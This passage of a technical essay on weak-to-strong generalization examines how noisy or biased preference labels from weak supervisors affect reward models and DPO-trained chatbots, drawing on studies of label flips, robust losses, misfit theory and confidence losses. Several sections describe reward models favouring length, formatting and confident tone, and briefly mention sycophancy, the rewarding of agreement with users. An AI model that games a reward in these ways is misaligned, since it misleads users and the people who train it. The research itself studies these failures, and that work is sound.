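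That is less than half, so the human labels were still better by this measure, but only slightly. The two sets of labels disagreed on 39.4% of pairs, and the human choice had the higher gold reward in about 56% of those disagreements. Over the whole dataset, the human labels therefore agreed with the gold reward model on only about 4.5% more of the pairs. Replacing one set of labels with the other changed much less than their 60.6% match suggests.

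The disagreements were also mostly over replies of similar quality. Where the labels matched, the average gold reward of the chosen reply was 2.27 higher than that of the rejected one. Where they differed, the two replies were on average only 0.36 apart. When GPT-4 was asked about the same pair ten times, its answers varied more often on the disputed pairs. Accuracy counts a mistake on a near-tie as heavily as one on an obvious pair, but learning to favor the slightly worse of two similar replies barely harms a chatbot. This is one reason the two measures can give different results.

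Another explanation is that a chatbot improves in training for reasons unrelated to which reply wins. Tao and Li trained one model only on the pairs where the weak label contradicted the human one. Its gold reward still rose by 1.79, more than two thirds of the 2.61 gain from the full set of weak labels. Before applying DPO, they had fine-tuned each model to imitate the chosen replies, and for a model that has never been trained as an assistant, either reply in a pair is a useful example of how an assistant answers. Every version of the chatbot gets this benefit, so label quality has less influence on the final score.

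Tao and Li also found that the size of the supervisor made little difference. Labels from OPT-125M, from models about 10 and 64 times as large, and from GPT-4 produced chatbots of similar quality. They take this as good news about small supervisors, but it could equally mean that the measure is barely sensitive to label quality. Results from Afzali and colleagues suggest the latter. When they rebuilt Tao and Li's procedure, its weak labels on the Anthropic data matched human choices only 52% to 53% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Labels this close to random are unlikely to reflect skill at judging replies, yet the resulting chatbots did about as well as those trained on human labels. With DPO, a 13-billion-parameter model beat its own starting version on 56.7% of requests after training on weak labels and on 56.9% after training on human ones. For a 14-billion-parameter model,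 the figures were 81.4% and 78.8%.

Wrong labels do make chatbots worse when they concern clear cases. Afzali and colleagues reversed human labels on pairs where one reply was much more harmful than the other, so that their weak model learned to prefer harmful replies. As the share of reversed labels rose from 5% to 20%, the harmlessness score of chatbots trained by Tao and Li's method fell from 70.1% to 62.2%.

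Their own method puts more weight on the clear cases. The weak model is an ordinary reward model that has learned from 30% of the human labels, and each pair that it labels gets the weight

C = 2 × (σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) − 0.5)

where r is the weak model's score. If the two goldfish poems score 2 and 1, the pair gets a weight of about 0.46. Equal scores give a weight of zero, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.91. With this weighting, chatbots beat their starting versions on about 69% of requests on average, against about 66% for chatbots trained on human labels for the same pairs. A 7-billion-parameter model even did better with it than with human labels for the entire dataset, by 70.6% to 65.1% on average over four sets of data.

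These are single training runs, and scores on different thirds of a test set often varied by several points, though the advantage shows up in most of the settings. Its source is harder to establish, because the weights both supply labels and determine which pairs count. Human labels with the same weights might do just as well or better, which would suggest that the advantage comes from choosing clear pairs and not from the weak model's judgment. Afzali and colleagues compared their method with unweighted human labels, which can't separate the effect of the labels from that of the weighting.

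Tao and Li present their findings as a challenge to those of Burns and colleagues, who measured only how well a reward model predicts preferences. Both results can be true. A student could recover only 10% of the accuracy gap with little harm to the chatbot if most of its remaining errors involve responses of nearly equal quality.

This is reassuring only as long as the replies to be judged resemble those the weak model learned from. Afzali and colleagues also tried a version in which the chatbot keeps writing new replies during training and the weak model judges them. The chatbot then beat its starting version on 55.1% of requests in the Anthropic data but only 46.2% of the summaries, so its summaries got worse. When a ready-made reward model of the same size as the weak model judged the replies instead, the figures were 85.3% and 66.9%. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, reward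 models also have to score replies written after people supplied the labels.

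## What random labelling errors do to each kind of task

The simplest explanation for the 2023 contrast is that people make more mistakes when they label preferences than when they write an answer key. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) cites estimates that 19% to 37% of crowd workers' preferences on one chat benchmark disagree with the reference judgment. SciQ has some questionable answers, but probably far fewer than that. This section examines what would follow if these mistakes were purely random, with every label equally likely to be wrong.

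### How flipped labels change what a model learns

Suppose that 90% of readers would pick the first goldfish poem, so p = 0.9, and that a recording error then reverses each choice with probability ε = 0.2. A label can favor the first poem in two ways. Either a reader picked it and no error occurred, or a reader picked the other poem and an error reversed the choice. The share of labels favoring the first poem is therefore

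p′ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

which here comes to 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.74. Subtracting one half from both sides gives p′ − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½). Random errors pull every probability toward 50% by the same factor, but as long as ε is below one half they never push one across it. With enough data, a reward model would still score the first poem higher and would only be less sure of it. The same equation holds if p is the probability that an annotator accepts "mesophilic organisms" as the answer to the cheese question.

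Random errors do increase the amount of data needed. Among n labels for one comparison, the favored side leads by n(1 − 2ε)(2p − 1) votes on average, while chance moves the lead by up to about √n. To keep the lead as large relative to this chance variation, n has to grow roughly as 1/(1 − 2ε)².

| Labels flipped | p = 0.9 becomes | Data needed compared with no flips |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.82 | 1.6 times |
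| 20% | 0.74 | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 0.66 | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 0.58 | 25 times |
| 45% | 0.54 | 100 times |

Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, so a model has to pool evidence across similar pairs, but the number of labels needed grows in much the same way. In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) proved that a simplified language model with d adjustable parameters, trained on n pairs with a suitably corrected loss, has an error at most of order √(d/n) / (1 − 2ε). To keep that bound fixed as ε rises, n must again grow as 1/(1 − 2ε)².

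Agreement rates give a rough idea of how much more data real preferences require because of random errors. The labelers for Ouyang and colleagues agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If every pair had one right answer and all the disagreement came from independent flips, two labels would agree with probability (1 − ε)² + ε². That puts ε at about 16%, which means 2.2 times as much data would be needed as with error-free labels. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites agreement of only about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers on the company's public dataset. The data needed would be about 4 times as much if both groups erred equally often, and about 15 times as much if the researchers were always right. These increases are substantial for a small dataset, but a developer with plenty of comparisons could accommodate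 them.

Close preferences take more labels to detect, even when no label is wrong. If only 60% of readers prefer the first of two poems, its lead is a fifth of what it would be if everyone agreed, so an equally clear result can take up to 25 times as many labels. Randomly flipped labels raise that number further. A preference dataset could therefore run short of labels sooner than a set of science questions with the same error rate.

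### Random errors in classification

Researchers worked out most of this for ordinary classification long before chatbots. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (*Learning with Noisy Labels*, 2013) proved that a classifier can learn from randomly flipped labels, even when positive and negative labels are flipped at different rates, if the training method allows for the difference. On an artificial dataset, their methods were more than 88% accurate with 40% of the labels corrupted.

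Unequal error rates cause trouble if nobody corrects for them. Suppose a supervisor randomly rejects 40% of right answers but accepts only 10% of wrong ones. An item with probability η of being right then gets the label "true" with probability 0.1 + 0.5η, which exceeds one half only when η is above 0.8. A student that fits these labels perfectly will answer "false" on an item that has a 70% chance of being right, and more data with the same error rates will not fix this.

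Preference pairs largely avoid this problem. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that swapping the two replies reverses the label. A reward model scores each reply separately, so it cannot represent a bias toward whichever reply comes first. Suppose an annotator wrongly rejects the better reply 10% of the time when it comes first and 40% of the time when it comes second. If the replies appear in random order, the effect on the reward model is the same as 25% random flips. Lopsided errors therefore harm true-or-false items more than preferences, which counts against the simple explanation. Preference pairs lose this protection if annotators favor something in the text itself, such as one chatbot's recognizable style, because a model can learn that pattern.

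Neural networks can also learn well when most of their labels are random. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) kept a set of correctly labeled images and added copies with random labels. On handwritten digits, a network was more than 90% accurate with 100 random labels per correct label. On photographs of ten kinds of object, another network reached 85% with ten random labels per correct one. Larger networks tended to tolerate the noise better, which is encouraging for strong student models.

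Their data requirements fit the square rule closely. With ten random labels per correct one, a network needed about 2,000 correct labels to reach 90% accuracy on the digits, or 22,000 labels in all. With 50 random labels per correct one, it needed 10,000 correct labels, or 510,000 in all. The total rose 23-fold, and the square rule predicts a 21-fold increase when the share of informative labels falls from 1 in 11 to 1 in 51.

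Human mistakes are harder to learn from than these artificial ones. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid three workers to label each of 50,000 small photographs of animals and vehicles. The workers were wrong on about 18% of the images. Taking a majority vote still left 9% of the labels wrong, compared with the roughly 6% expected if errors had been independent and spread evenly over the nine wrong categories. The vote helped less because several workers often made the same mistake on the same picture. They confused trucks with cars far more often than with frogs, for example. Methods for learning from noisy labels consistently did worse on these labels than on artificial ones. The reassuring results on random flips therefore apply only to the random part of human error, whether the task is factual or not.

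### Flipping labels in preference data

The same test on reward models gives a similar result. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) reversed 30% of the training labels in four public preference datasets, then trained reward models from four language models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. The reward models kept 78.9% to 95.4% of their best accuracy on held-out pairs.

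These percentages make the models look somewhat more robust than they are, because a model that guesses scores 50%. A fall from 70% to 63% keeps 90% of the accuracy but only 13 of the 20 points above guessing. The worst case was a 7-billion-parameter model trained on Anthropic's data, where an accuracy of 70% with clean labels would have dropped to about 55%. The chat version of the same model kept 92.7% of its clean-label accuracy on the same data, so the loss depended on the model as well as the error rate.

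The losses are about what one would expect from less data. On a dataset of safety preferences, Shen and colleagues found that doubling the number of pairs raised accuracy by 2.4% to 4.7%, depending on the model. Flipping 30% of labels is like dividing the data by 6.25, or halving it about 2.6 times, which should lower accuracy by 6% to 12%. The measured losses ranged from 5.6% to 15.1%.

The models' predicted probabilities also moved closer to 0.5 as the researchers flipped more labels, as the algebra implies, but few crossed it. They moved faster on Anthropic's data than on some of the other datasets, which the researchers took as a sign that its labels were noisier to begin with. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) cites reports that more than 25% of the labels in that dataset are inconsistent. If 25% were already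 random errors, flipping 30% of all the labels at random would bring the total to 40%.

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) replaced some labels with random ones instead of reversing them. They used HelpSteer2, in which annotators grade each pair of replies on a seven-level scale, from one reply being much better, through a tie, to the other being much better. A random grade favors the wrong reply three times in seven, so replacing 25% of the grades reverses about 11% of the preferences. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the resulting data and tested it on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two replies higher.

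| Grades replaced at random | Preferences reversed | Average accuracy on RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 11% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 21% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 32% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 43% | 53.2% |

In the last row, the right reply is graded higher as often as the wrong one, and the rest are ties, so the model had nothing to learn from. With 75% of the grades replaced, about as many preferences were reversed as in the experiments by Shen and colleagues, and the model kept 86% of the accuracy it had with clean grades, well within the range they found. Small differences in the table are unreliable, though. On the reasoning questions, accuracy rose from 62% to 72% as the random share went from 50% to 75%, and even the model trained entirely on random grades scored 67%.

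Reward models can also help find errors in their own training data. Wang and colleagues trained ten of them on Anthropic's dataset, each with the pairs in a different order. On about a quarter of the pairs, the models on average scored the rejected reply higher, even though they had trained on the label that rejected it. The researchers then trained a new model only on pairs from the fifth of the data where the ten models' scores most strongly contradicted the labels. It did worse than chance on held-out pairs, and reversing those labels made it much better.

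We would expect this if most labels are right and training averages out scattered mistakes. On the 500 held-out pairs where the ten models disagreed most with the human label, GPT-4 agreed with the label only 16% of the time. Most of those labels were therefore probably wrong, although models this similar could sometimes all make the same mistake on a correctly labelled pair.

### Why chatbots can suffer more than reward models

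Gao and colleagues reached a less comforting conclusion. They used an 11-billion-parameter reward model as the reference judge to label pairs of replies written by a much smaller model. They then introduced errors into the labels at rates from 5% to 50% and trained the smaller model on them with DPO. Finally, they used the judge to compare the smaller model's replies from before and after DPO. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts and responding to requests for help from Anthropic's dataset.

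When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, raising the error rate by ten percentage points lowered the chatbot's win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Even at 45%, the trained chatbot won more than half the comparisons, but with entirely random labels it lost to its starting version.

These results are compatible with those on reward models, because pairwise accuracy depends only on which reply scores higher. In DPO, however, the size of the preference also determines how far the chatbot changes. At the setting used in these experiments, a chatbot that perfectly fitted labels with 30% flipped would increase its odds of giving the better reply over the worse one 5.4-fold. The increase would be only 2.3-fold with 40% flipped and 1.5-fold with 45%. All three chatbots would have the same pairwise accuracy, but the one trained with 45%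 flipped would have barely changed, and errors from limited data can easily outweigh such a small improvement.

In one version, mistakes that were more likely on close calls did about as much harm as uniform flips at the same rate. This is a little surprising, since Tao and Li's results suggest that mistakes on near-ties barely matter. But an error rate of 40% requires many mistakes on clear pairs too.

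The experiments by Gao and colleagues give developers good reason to care about noisy preferences, but they included no factual task for comparison, so they don't show that noise harms preference tasks more than factual ones. The 2023 result from Burns and colleagues is based on pairwise accuracy, so the reward-model experiments match it more closely.

### Losses that correct for flips

If the error rate is known, a training loss can cancel the average effect of random flips. Let L(A) be the ordinary penalty if A is the winner and L(B) the penalty if B is. When the recorded winner is A, the robust version of DPO proposed by Chowdhury and colleagues uses

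[(1 − ε)L(A) − εL(B)] / (1 − 2ε)

The same formula works for a reward model because a preference pair is also a two-way choice. In the goldfish example, with ε = 0.2, the correction changes the penalty from 0.31 to −0.02 if the label favors the first poem and from 1.31 to 1.65 if it favors the second. If the first poem is the true winner, the label favors it 80% of the time, so the average penalty is 0.8 × (−0.02) + 0.2 × 1.65, or about 0.31, the same as with a clean label. Natarajan and colleagues had already derived this correction for classification.

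The correction matters most for the sizes of the scores. With 20% of labels flipped, a true score difference of 2 produces labels that look like a difference of 0.99, while a true difference of 4 looks like 1.32 rather than 1.98. No single set of scores fits both, so an uncorrected reward model learns distorted scores and can rank a few replies wrongly if some face much easier rivals than others. The corrected loss removes this distortion on average, but makes individual penalties vary more, from −0.02 to 1.65. It does not recover the information lost to the flips, so the extra data is still necessary.

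On film-review sentiment and Anthropic's preference data, Chowdhury and colleagues found that their method withstood added label flips better than ordinary DPO or label smoothing, which trains the model to be less certain of every label. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) also found DPO vulnerable to flipped pairs and proposed changing how much weight each pair gets. Fujisawa and colleagues proved that under both of these methods, a flipped pair keeps some influence however low a probability the model assigns to its label. Their own loss reduces that influence toward zero. When they used it to find and remove suspect pairs from Anthropic's data, chatbots trained by several methods improved.

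In 2023, Burns and colleagues tried a loss designed for noisy labels and found no improvement over the ordinary one. They also added random noise to the weak labels, hoping to make the supervisor harder to imitate. The students imitated it less closely, especially early in training, but did not become more accurate. The researchers did not tune every method fully, so these results are weak evidence against these methods. Wang and colleagues found that standard methods for noisy labels were also poorly suited to human preferences, and blamed the assumption that errors do not depend on the item.

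### Random errors and the chat result

In a weak-to-strong experiment, human labelling mistakes reach the student only through the supervisor, whose own error rate is usually much higher. In the 2023 chat experiments, the least accurate models were right about 60% of the time. If such a supervisor flipped labels independently at random, a student would need about 25 times as much data as with clean labels. With that much data, it would approach the strong ceiling (a PGR of 1) on chat just as on science questions. Mistakes in the test labels would still change the measured PGR, but not what the student learned.

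Scarce data could still produce a low PGR. HelpSteer2 has about 8,700 training pairs, but with 40% of the labels flipped, they would provide only as much information as about 350 clean pairs. Nobody outside OpenAI can rule this out from the numbers alone without knowing the size of the 2023 chat dataset.

Two other results make it unlikely that random errors are the main cause. In experiments by Lang and colleagues, GPT-2's labels were about 65% accurate on both SciQ and BoolQ, so random flips would have multiplied the data needed by about 11 or 12 on each. Yet the student recovered 46% of the gap on SciQ and 4% on BoolQ. The datasets differ in size and difficulty, but the error rate clearly does not determine how much of the gap the student recovers.

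More tellingly, the largest students trained on the chat data began losing accuracy before they had finished one pass through the data. They were seeing every pair for the first time, so they could not have been memorizing individual mistakes. Random errors would have slowed their progress, but each new batch of labels would still have favored the better replies on average. A steady decline is much easier to explain if the supervisor's errors followed a pattern that the students gradually learned.

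## Systematic errors that the student can copy

More data can help a student overcome a supervisor's random errors, but not the errors of an equally accurate science supervisor that accepts any answer that sounds like physics. The student can match every label from that supervisor with the rule "right, or sounds like physics", and more data only makes the rule clearer. If the supervisor is 80% accurate, the student will be too, so its PGR is zero.

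Copied errors could explain the 2023 contrast if small reward models make more systematic errors than small benchmark classifiers do. The explanation also requires that the student can easily learn the pattern in these errors, and more easily on preferences than on benchmarks.

### The same error rate with different patterns

Burns and colleagues used linear probes on SciQ to test the effect of copyable errors. These probes are simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input and leave the model unchanged. They recorded a mid-sized model's activations as it processed each item. Each supervisor received only some of these activations. Its student received the same ones plus others, so it could reproduce the supervisor exactly by ignoring the extras. The supervisors trained on 10,000 correctly labeled items and then labeled another 13,000.

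The students were hardly more accurate than their supervisors, and agreed with them much more often than the supervisors were right. When students instead trained on correct labels with random flips, at the same overall accuracy, they became much more accurate than their labels. A third version added random flips to the labels of a supervisor that saw 300 numbers per item. The students averaged away the random errors but kept the systematic ones, so they ended up about as accurate as that supervisor had been before the flips.

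The researchers also fine-tuned whole models on language benchmarks. They started from the correct labels and reversed just enough of them to match a real weak supervisor's accuracy, choosing which ones to reverse in five ways:

- at random
- on the longest prompts
- on the shortest prompts
- on the items where the strong ceiling was least sure
- on the items where the strong ceiling was most confidently right

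The PGR varied widely, although every set of labels was equally accurate. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout training. With a real small model's errors, they often improved at first and then began to reproduce the mistakes. This happened much faster when the errors were on the longest prompts. Students therefore seem to learn a small model's natural errors more easily than random ones, but more slowly than a rule about length.

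A preference for longer replies should be even easier for a student to copy than reversed labels on long prompts. The student only has to compare two lengths, whereas copying the reversed labels requires it to work out the right answer and then contradict it whenever the prompt is long.

In the most extreme test, the researchers put the weak label in the prompt by adding "I think this is correct" or "I think this is incorrect" after each item, depending on the supervisor's answer, and then asked the student what it thought. The mean PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. The student still had all its knowledge of the subject, but it could match the labels perfectly without using it. Real biases are harder to detect than a label printed in the prompt, so the test mainly shows a risk for future models that can predict human judgments well.

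### When disagreeing with the supervisor is an improvement

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, linked a student's improvement to its misfit, meaning how far its predictions remain from the weak labels after training. They proved that, under certain assumptions,

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

The supervisor's error is the average squared difference between its predictions and the truth, and the student's error is defined the same way. The misfit is the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the supervisor's. If the supervisor's error is 0.20 and the misfit is 0.05, the student's error is at most 0.15.

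In the proof, each possible set of predictions is a point, and squared distance measures how much two sets differ. A student that keeps its pretrained representation and refits only its last layer can reach only some of these points. Training takes it to the reachable point nearest the weak labels. The theorem assumes that the truth is also reachable and that the reachable points form a convex set, meaning that any blend of two reachable points is reachable too. The lines from the student to the weak labels and to the truth then meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras, the squared distance between the weak labels and the truth is at least the sum of the student's squared distances from each.

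Intuitively, the misfit is the part of the weak labels that the student could not express. Since the student could express the truth, that part must have been error. The theorem also fits the linear-probe experiment, where the student could express everything its supervisor expressed, so it had almost no misfit and almost no gain.

In experiments with artificial data and three sets of molecular properties, Charikar and colleagues found that the student's gain in accuracy was close to the misfit. But when they swapped the models, making the one with the worse representation the student, the misfit matched the student's loss of accuracy instead. So disagreement with a supervisor is a good sign only if the student can represent the task well.

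The original theorem covers numerical predictions under squared error, but preference labels are choices between two options. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to other measures of error, including those used for classification. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar guarantee for training with reverse KL divergence. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and its value depends on which distribution comes first. The reverse form puts the student's distribution first, whereas ordinary training starts with the supervisor's.

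The researchers tested this on preference pairs with GPT-2 models, using Anthropic's helpfulness data and a harmlessness dataset. Reverse KL produced a better student than ordinary KL in all 12 settings, but students trained with reversed objectives still did worse than their supervisors in two of them. The researchers note that fine-tuning a complex model on limited data may violate the theorem's assumptions, and their students had only 4,000 weakly labeled pairs.

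Under the misfit theory, PGR can be low for preferences for two reasons. The supervisor may follow a rule that the student can express, such as favoring longer responses, so the student adopts the rule and has little misfit. Or the student may represent human preferences poorly, so it can disagree with its supervisor often and still gain little. Measuring how often the student and supervisor agree should help distinguish these cases.

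*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) analyzes how a student corrects individual wrong labels. Its theorem has two main conditions. Wrongly labeled items must have enough correctly labeled neighbors, such as paraphrases of the same text, and the student must usually give neighbors the same answer. A student that copies a wrong label will then also contradict many correct labels nearby, so it fits the training data better by overriding the error.

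One example is a crude rule for labeling film reviews. It labels a review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appears more often, and otherwise gives no label. A student that only weighs individual words can copy the rule exactly by looking for those two. The student in the experiment was instead a simple classifier trained on a pretrained language model's embeddings of the reviews.

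| True class of the review | Labels the rule got wrong | Student's errors, worst of five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 4% |
| Positive | 33% | 35% |

The student corrected most of the supervisor's errors on negative reviews, but on balance it corrected none on positive reviews and evidently copied the errors there. The researchers used paraphrases to measure how well each class met the neighbor condition, and negative reviews scored 0.85 while positive reviews scored 0.50.

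This theory predicts that a student will have trouble correcting preference errors if the supervisor favors longer replies. Paraphrasing two replies usually leaves the longer one longer, so most neighbors of a wrongly labeled pair will have the same wrong label. The student could correct the error only if it treated a concise reply and a padded version of it as neighbors. By contrast, a small model with partial knowledge of a science fact may get it right in one wording and wrong in another, in which case the neighbors help the student correct the error. If small models usually fail this way on SciQ, the theory would predict the contrast that Burns and colleagues found. The published experiments covered here don't compare the neighbors of wrongly labeled items on the two tasks.

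### Length, formatting and tone

Reward models do use shortcuts. To build the benchmark *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o write a right and a wrong reply to each request. They then made three versions of each reply: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with formatting such as headings and bold type. In the hardest comparisons, the wrong reply has the more elaborate style. Skywork-Reward, one of the best reward models at the time, chose the right reply in only 46.6% of these comparisons, while random guessing would average 50%.

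One of their examples asks about Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment in which a cat is both alive and dead. A reward model gave 4.48 to a reply that correctly named quantum superposition and 4.47 to the same sentence with "entanglement" in its place. A wrong reply with an extra clause about "the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics" scored 4.66. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, these scores give the correct reply about a 50% chance of beating the "entanglement" version, and the longer wrong reply a 54% chance of beating the correct one.

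Many such features can be detected without understanding the reply. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures length bias by counting characters, and other style biases by counting paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and the symbols that produce bold type. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that longer replies are over-represented among the chosen ones in preference datasets, so a model can fit the labels better by learning to favor length. Length also tends to correlate with agreeing with the user and sounding confident. Penalizing length alone can therefore push a model toward those habits instead.

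*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each model compared a wrong answer with a right one, first at ordinary length and then with the right answer padded from about 170 words to nearly 480. A model with no length bias would choose the right answer equally often in both cases. The oldest of the five, built on a small language model called DeBERTa, did no better than chance at ordinary length but usually chose the right answer once it was padded. Several newer models penalized padding, sometimes enough to prefer a concise wrong answer.

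All five also preferred a wrong answer stated plainly to the same answer introduced with "I'm not entirely sure". When the right answer began with that phrase, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average.

The researchers reduced the length and uncertainty biases by removing a single direction from a model's activations. Such a bias should be easy for a student to copy, because the student needs to adjust only one direction. The method did not work well on sycophancy, the tendency to reward agreement with the user. Sycophancy may therefore be harder to copy than a length bias, although a bias that is hard to remove from a trained model isn't necessarily hard to learn.

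Copying can explain the low PGR on chat only if weak reward models rely on shortcuts more than strong ones do. If the supervisor and the ceiling favored length equally, the student would lose nothing relative to the ceiling by copying that preference. The difference between DeBERTa and the newer models is not clear evidence that weaker models rely on shortcuts more, because it may be due to training data rather than ability. The newer models' developers had curated the data to remove the preference for long replies.

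On RM-Bench, Nemotron, with 340 billion parameters, got 69.5% of all comparisons right, while a Skywork model with 8 billion got 70.1%. These scores average easy and hard styles, and the two models were trained differently, but they suggest that size alone doesn't stop a reward model from using shortcuts. These studies show that reward models of many sizes use shortcuts, but not that weak ones use them more.

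How a reward model computes its score also affects how well it generalizes. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared reward models that have a separate output layer with ones that derive the score from the probability the language model assigns to the reply, as in DPO. They trained both types from the same six language models on the same data. The second type relied more on the particular words in a reply and usually did worse on paraphrased or translated replies. Burns and colleagues used a separate output layer, so their supervisors were the less vulnerable type.

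It is also debatable how much of the preference for length is an error. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that people often favor detailed replies, which tend to be longer, and sometimes ask for them. RM-Bench counts a reply as right if its content is correct, whereas in the 2023 chat experiments the right reply was the one a person had chosen. If people in those experiments chose the longer reply because it was longer, a model that did the same was counted as right.

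Suppose people choose the longer of two replies 60% of the time. A supervisor that always picks the longer one would be about as accurate as the worst models in the 2023 chat experiments. A student trained on its labels would learn only to pick the longer reply, so it would also score 60%. With a ceiling of 72%, the student's PGR would be zero. Real reward models are surely not this crude, but a milder version of this problem could lower the PGR to 10%.

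### Signs of copying in the chat experiments

Student–supervisor agreement is the share of test items on which the two models give the same answer. On a two-way task, they agree when both are right or both are wrong. Suppose the supervisor is 70% accurate, and the student agrees with 90% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. They then agree on 63% + 18% = 81% of items. The student is also right on the supervisor errors it doesn't copy, so its accuracy is 63% + 12% = 75%. Agreement is higher than the student's accuracy whenever the student copies more than half of the supervisor's errors.

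Burns and colleagues found that students agreed closely with their supervisors on language, chess and chat tasks, often at rates well above the supervisor's accuracy. Students were therefore copying some errors on every task. Larger students agreed with their supervisors less, even though they had more capacity to imitate them and no instruction about when to depart from the labels. On the language benchmarks, agreement fell most on items the supervisor got wrong. The researchers suggest that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller models, at least with limited data.

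Larger students also agreed less with the supervisor on chat, which doesn't fit the copying explanation well. If they failed on preferences because they were better at learning the supervisor's shortcuts, their agreement should have risen. On the benchmarks, PGR rose with student size as agreement fell, but on chat it stayed roughly flat.

The value of disagreement depends on how often the student is right when it disagrees with its supervisor. Suppose a student scores 61.2% and its supervisor 60%. If they disagree on 4% of pairs, the student must be right on 2.6% and wrong on 1.4%. It is usually right when it disagrees, but it seldom disagrees. If they disagree on 20% of pairs, the student must be right on 10.6% and wrong on 9.4%, so it disagrees often but does little better than guessing when it does. Copying is the main problem only in the first case. The falling agreement on chat suggests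 that larger students moved toward the second case, though how far they moved also matters.

Stopping training early, at the best possible moment, added only about 5 points of PGR on chat, compared with about 15 on the language benchmarks. Errors that the students learned late in training therefore account for a small part of the shortfall of about 90 points on chat. The 5 points may be a slight overestimate, because the researchers picked the best moment using noisy test scores.

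But early stopping can't undo an error that the student learned at the beginning. Students picked up the errors on the longest prompts much faster than a small model's natural errors. A student could likewise learn to favor longer replies in its first few hundred pairs, and its accuracy would then never reach a peak at which to stop. Early stopping's small benefit on chat is good evidence against slow copying but much weaker evidence against shortcuts that students learn immediately.

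Chat students close in size to their supervisors also had a low PGR, but copying is a poor explanation for it. Their accuracy was typically still rising when training ended, so copied errors were not yet lowering it.

Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, also found errors that students did not simply inherit. They trained chatbots in four ways on two preference datasets, one of them Anthropic's, and measured the share of the strong model's errors that it made confidently while the weak model was nearly undecided. This share was most closely related to how much the strong model's own scores varied, and only weakly to how the two models' scores moved together.

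That is some evidence for a cause other than copying, but it has two limitations. A model whose scores vary widely will tend to make more confident errors of every type, so part of the relationship may be true by definition. The measure also excludes cases where both models are confidently wrong, which is where one would look for a copied shortcut.

Copying the supervisor's errors probably explains part of the low PGR on chat, and it is the best explanation for the largest students' declining accuracy. It is unlikely to explain the whole shortfall unless the students learned most of the damaging patterns almost immediately. One could test for copying with pairs where people preferred the shorter or plainer reply, such as those that *BiasReducer* (2026) selects from 140,000 human comparisons. If a student is learning a shortcut from its supervisor, its accuracy should fall on these pairs early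 in training while rising on others.

### Rewarding the student's own confidence

If a student knows better than its supervisor, one remedy is to reward it for trusting itself. Burns and colleagues did this with an auxiliary confidence loss:

L = (1 − α) × CE(f, w) + α × CE(f, f̂)

Here f is the student's probability that an item is true, w is the weak label, and f̂ is the student's own answer rounded to 1 or 0. CE is cross-entropy, the standard penalty for a prediction that differs from its target. The weight α sets how much the student's own answer counts. In effect, the student trains on a blended target, (1 − α)w + αf̂.

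The researchers round the answers using a threshold at the median of each batch, so that exactly half of the items count as true. This suits benchmarks with equal numbers of true and false items, and keeps the student from predicting with high confidence that nearly everything is true. The weight α rises from zero over the first fifth of training to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

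Suppose the physics-minded supervisor gives the wrong answer "muon effect" an 80% chance of being right, while a large student gives it 30%, which is below the median and so counts as 0. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.2, and the loss pushes the student away from the supervisor's mistake. But if the two models give those same probabilities to the correct answer, "Coriolis effect", the target is still 0.2, because the formula doesn't take into account which answer is correct. The loss then strengthens the student's error.

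Once α passes 0.5, the blended target favors the student's own rounded answer, whatever the weak label is. For the largest students, this happens about 13% of the way through training. Weak labels on similar items can still change the student's answers later, but most of the supervisor's useful influence has to come early. The method therefore relies on the student learning to answer well from a fairly small number of weak labels.

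The confidence loss usually helped on the language benchmarks. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median PGR rose from about 25% to nearly 80%, mostly because the student copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, the benefit of ideal early stopping over stopping on weak labels also shrank from about 15 points to 5. Smaller students did slightly worse with the confidence loss, as one would expect if their own predictions were less reliable.

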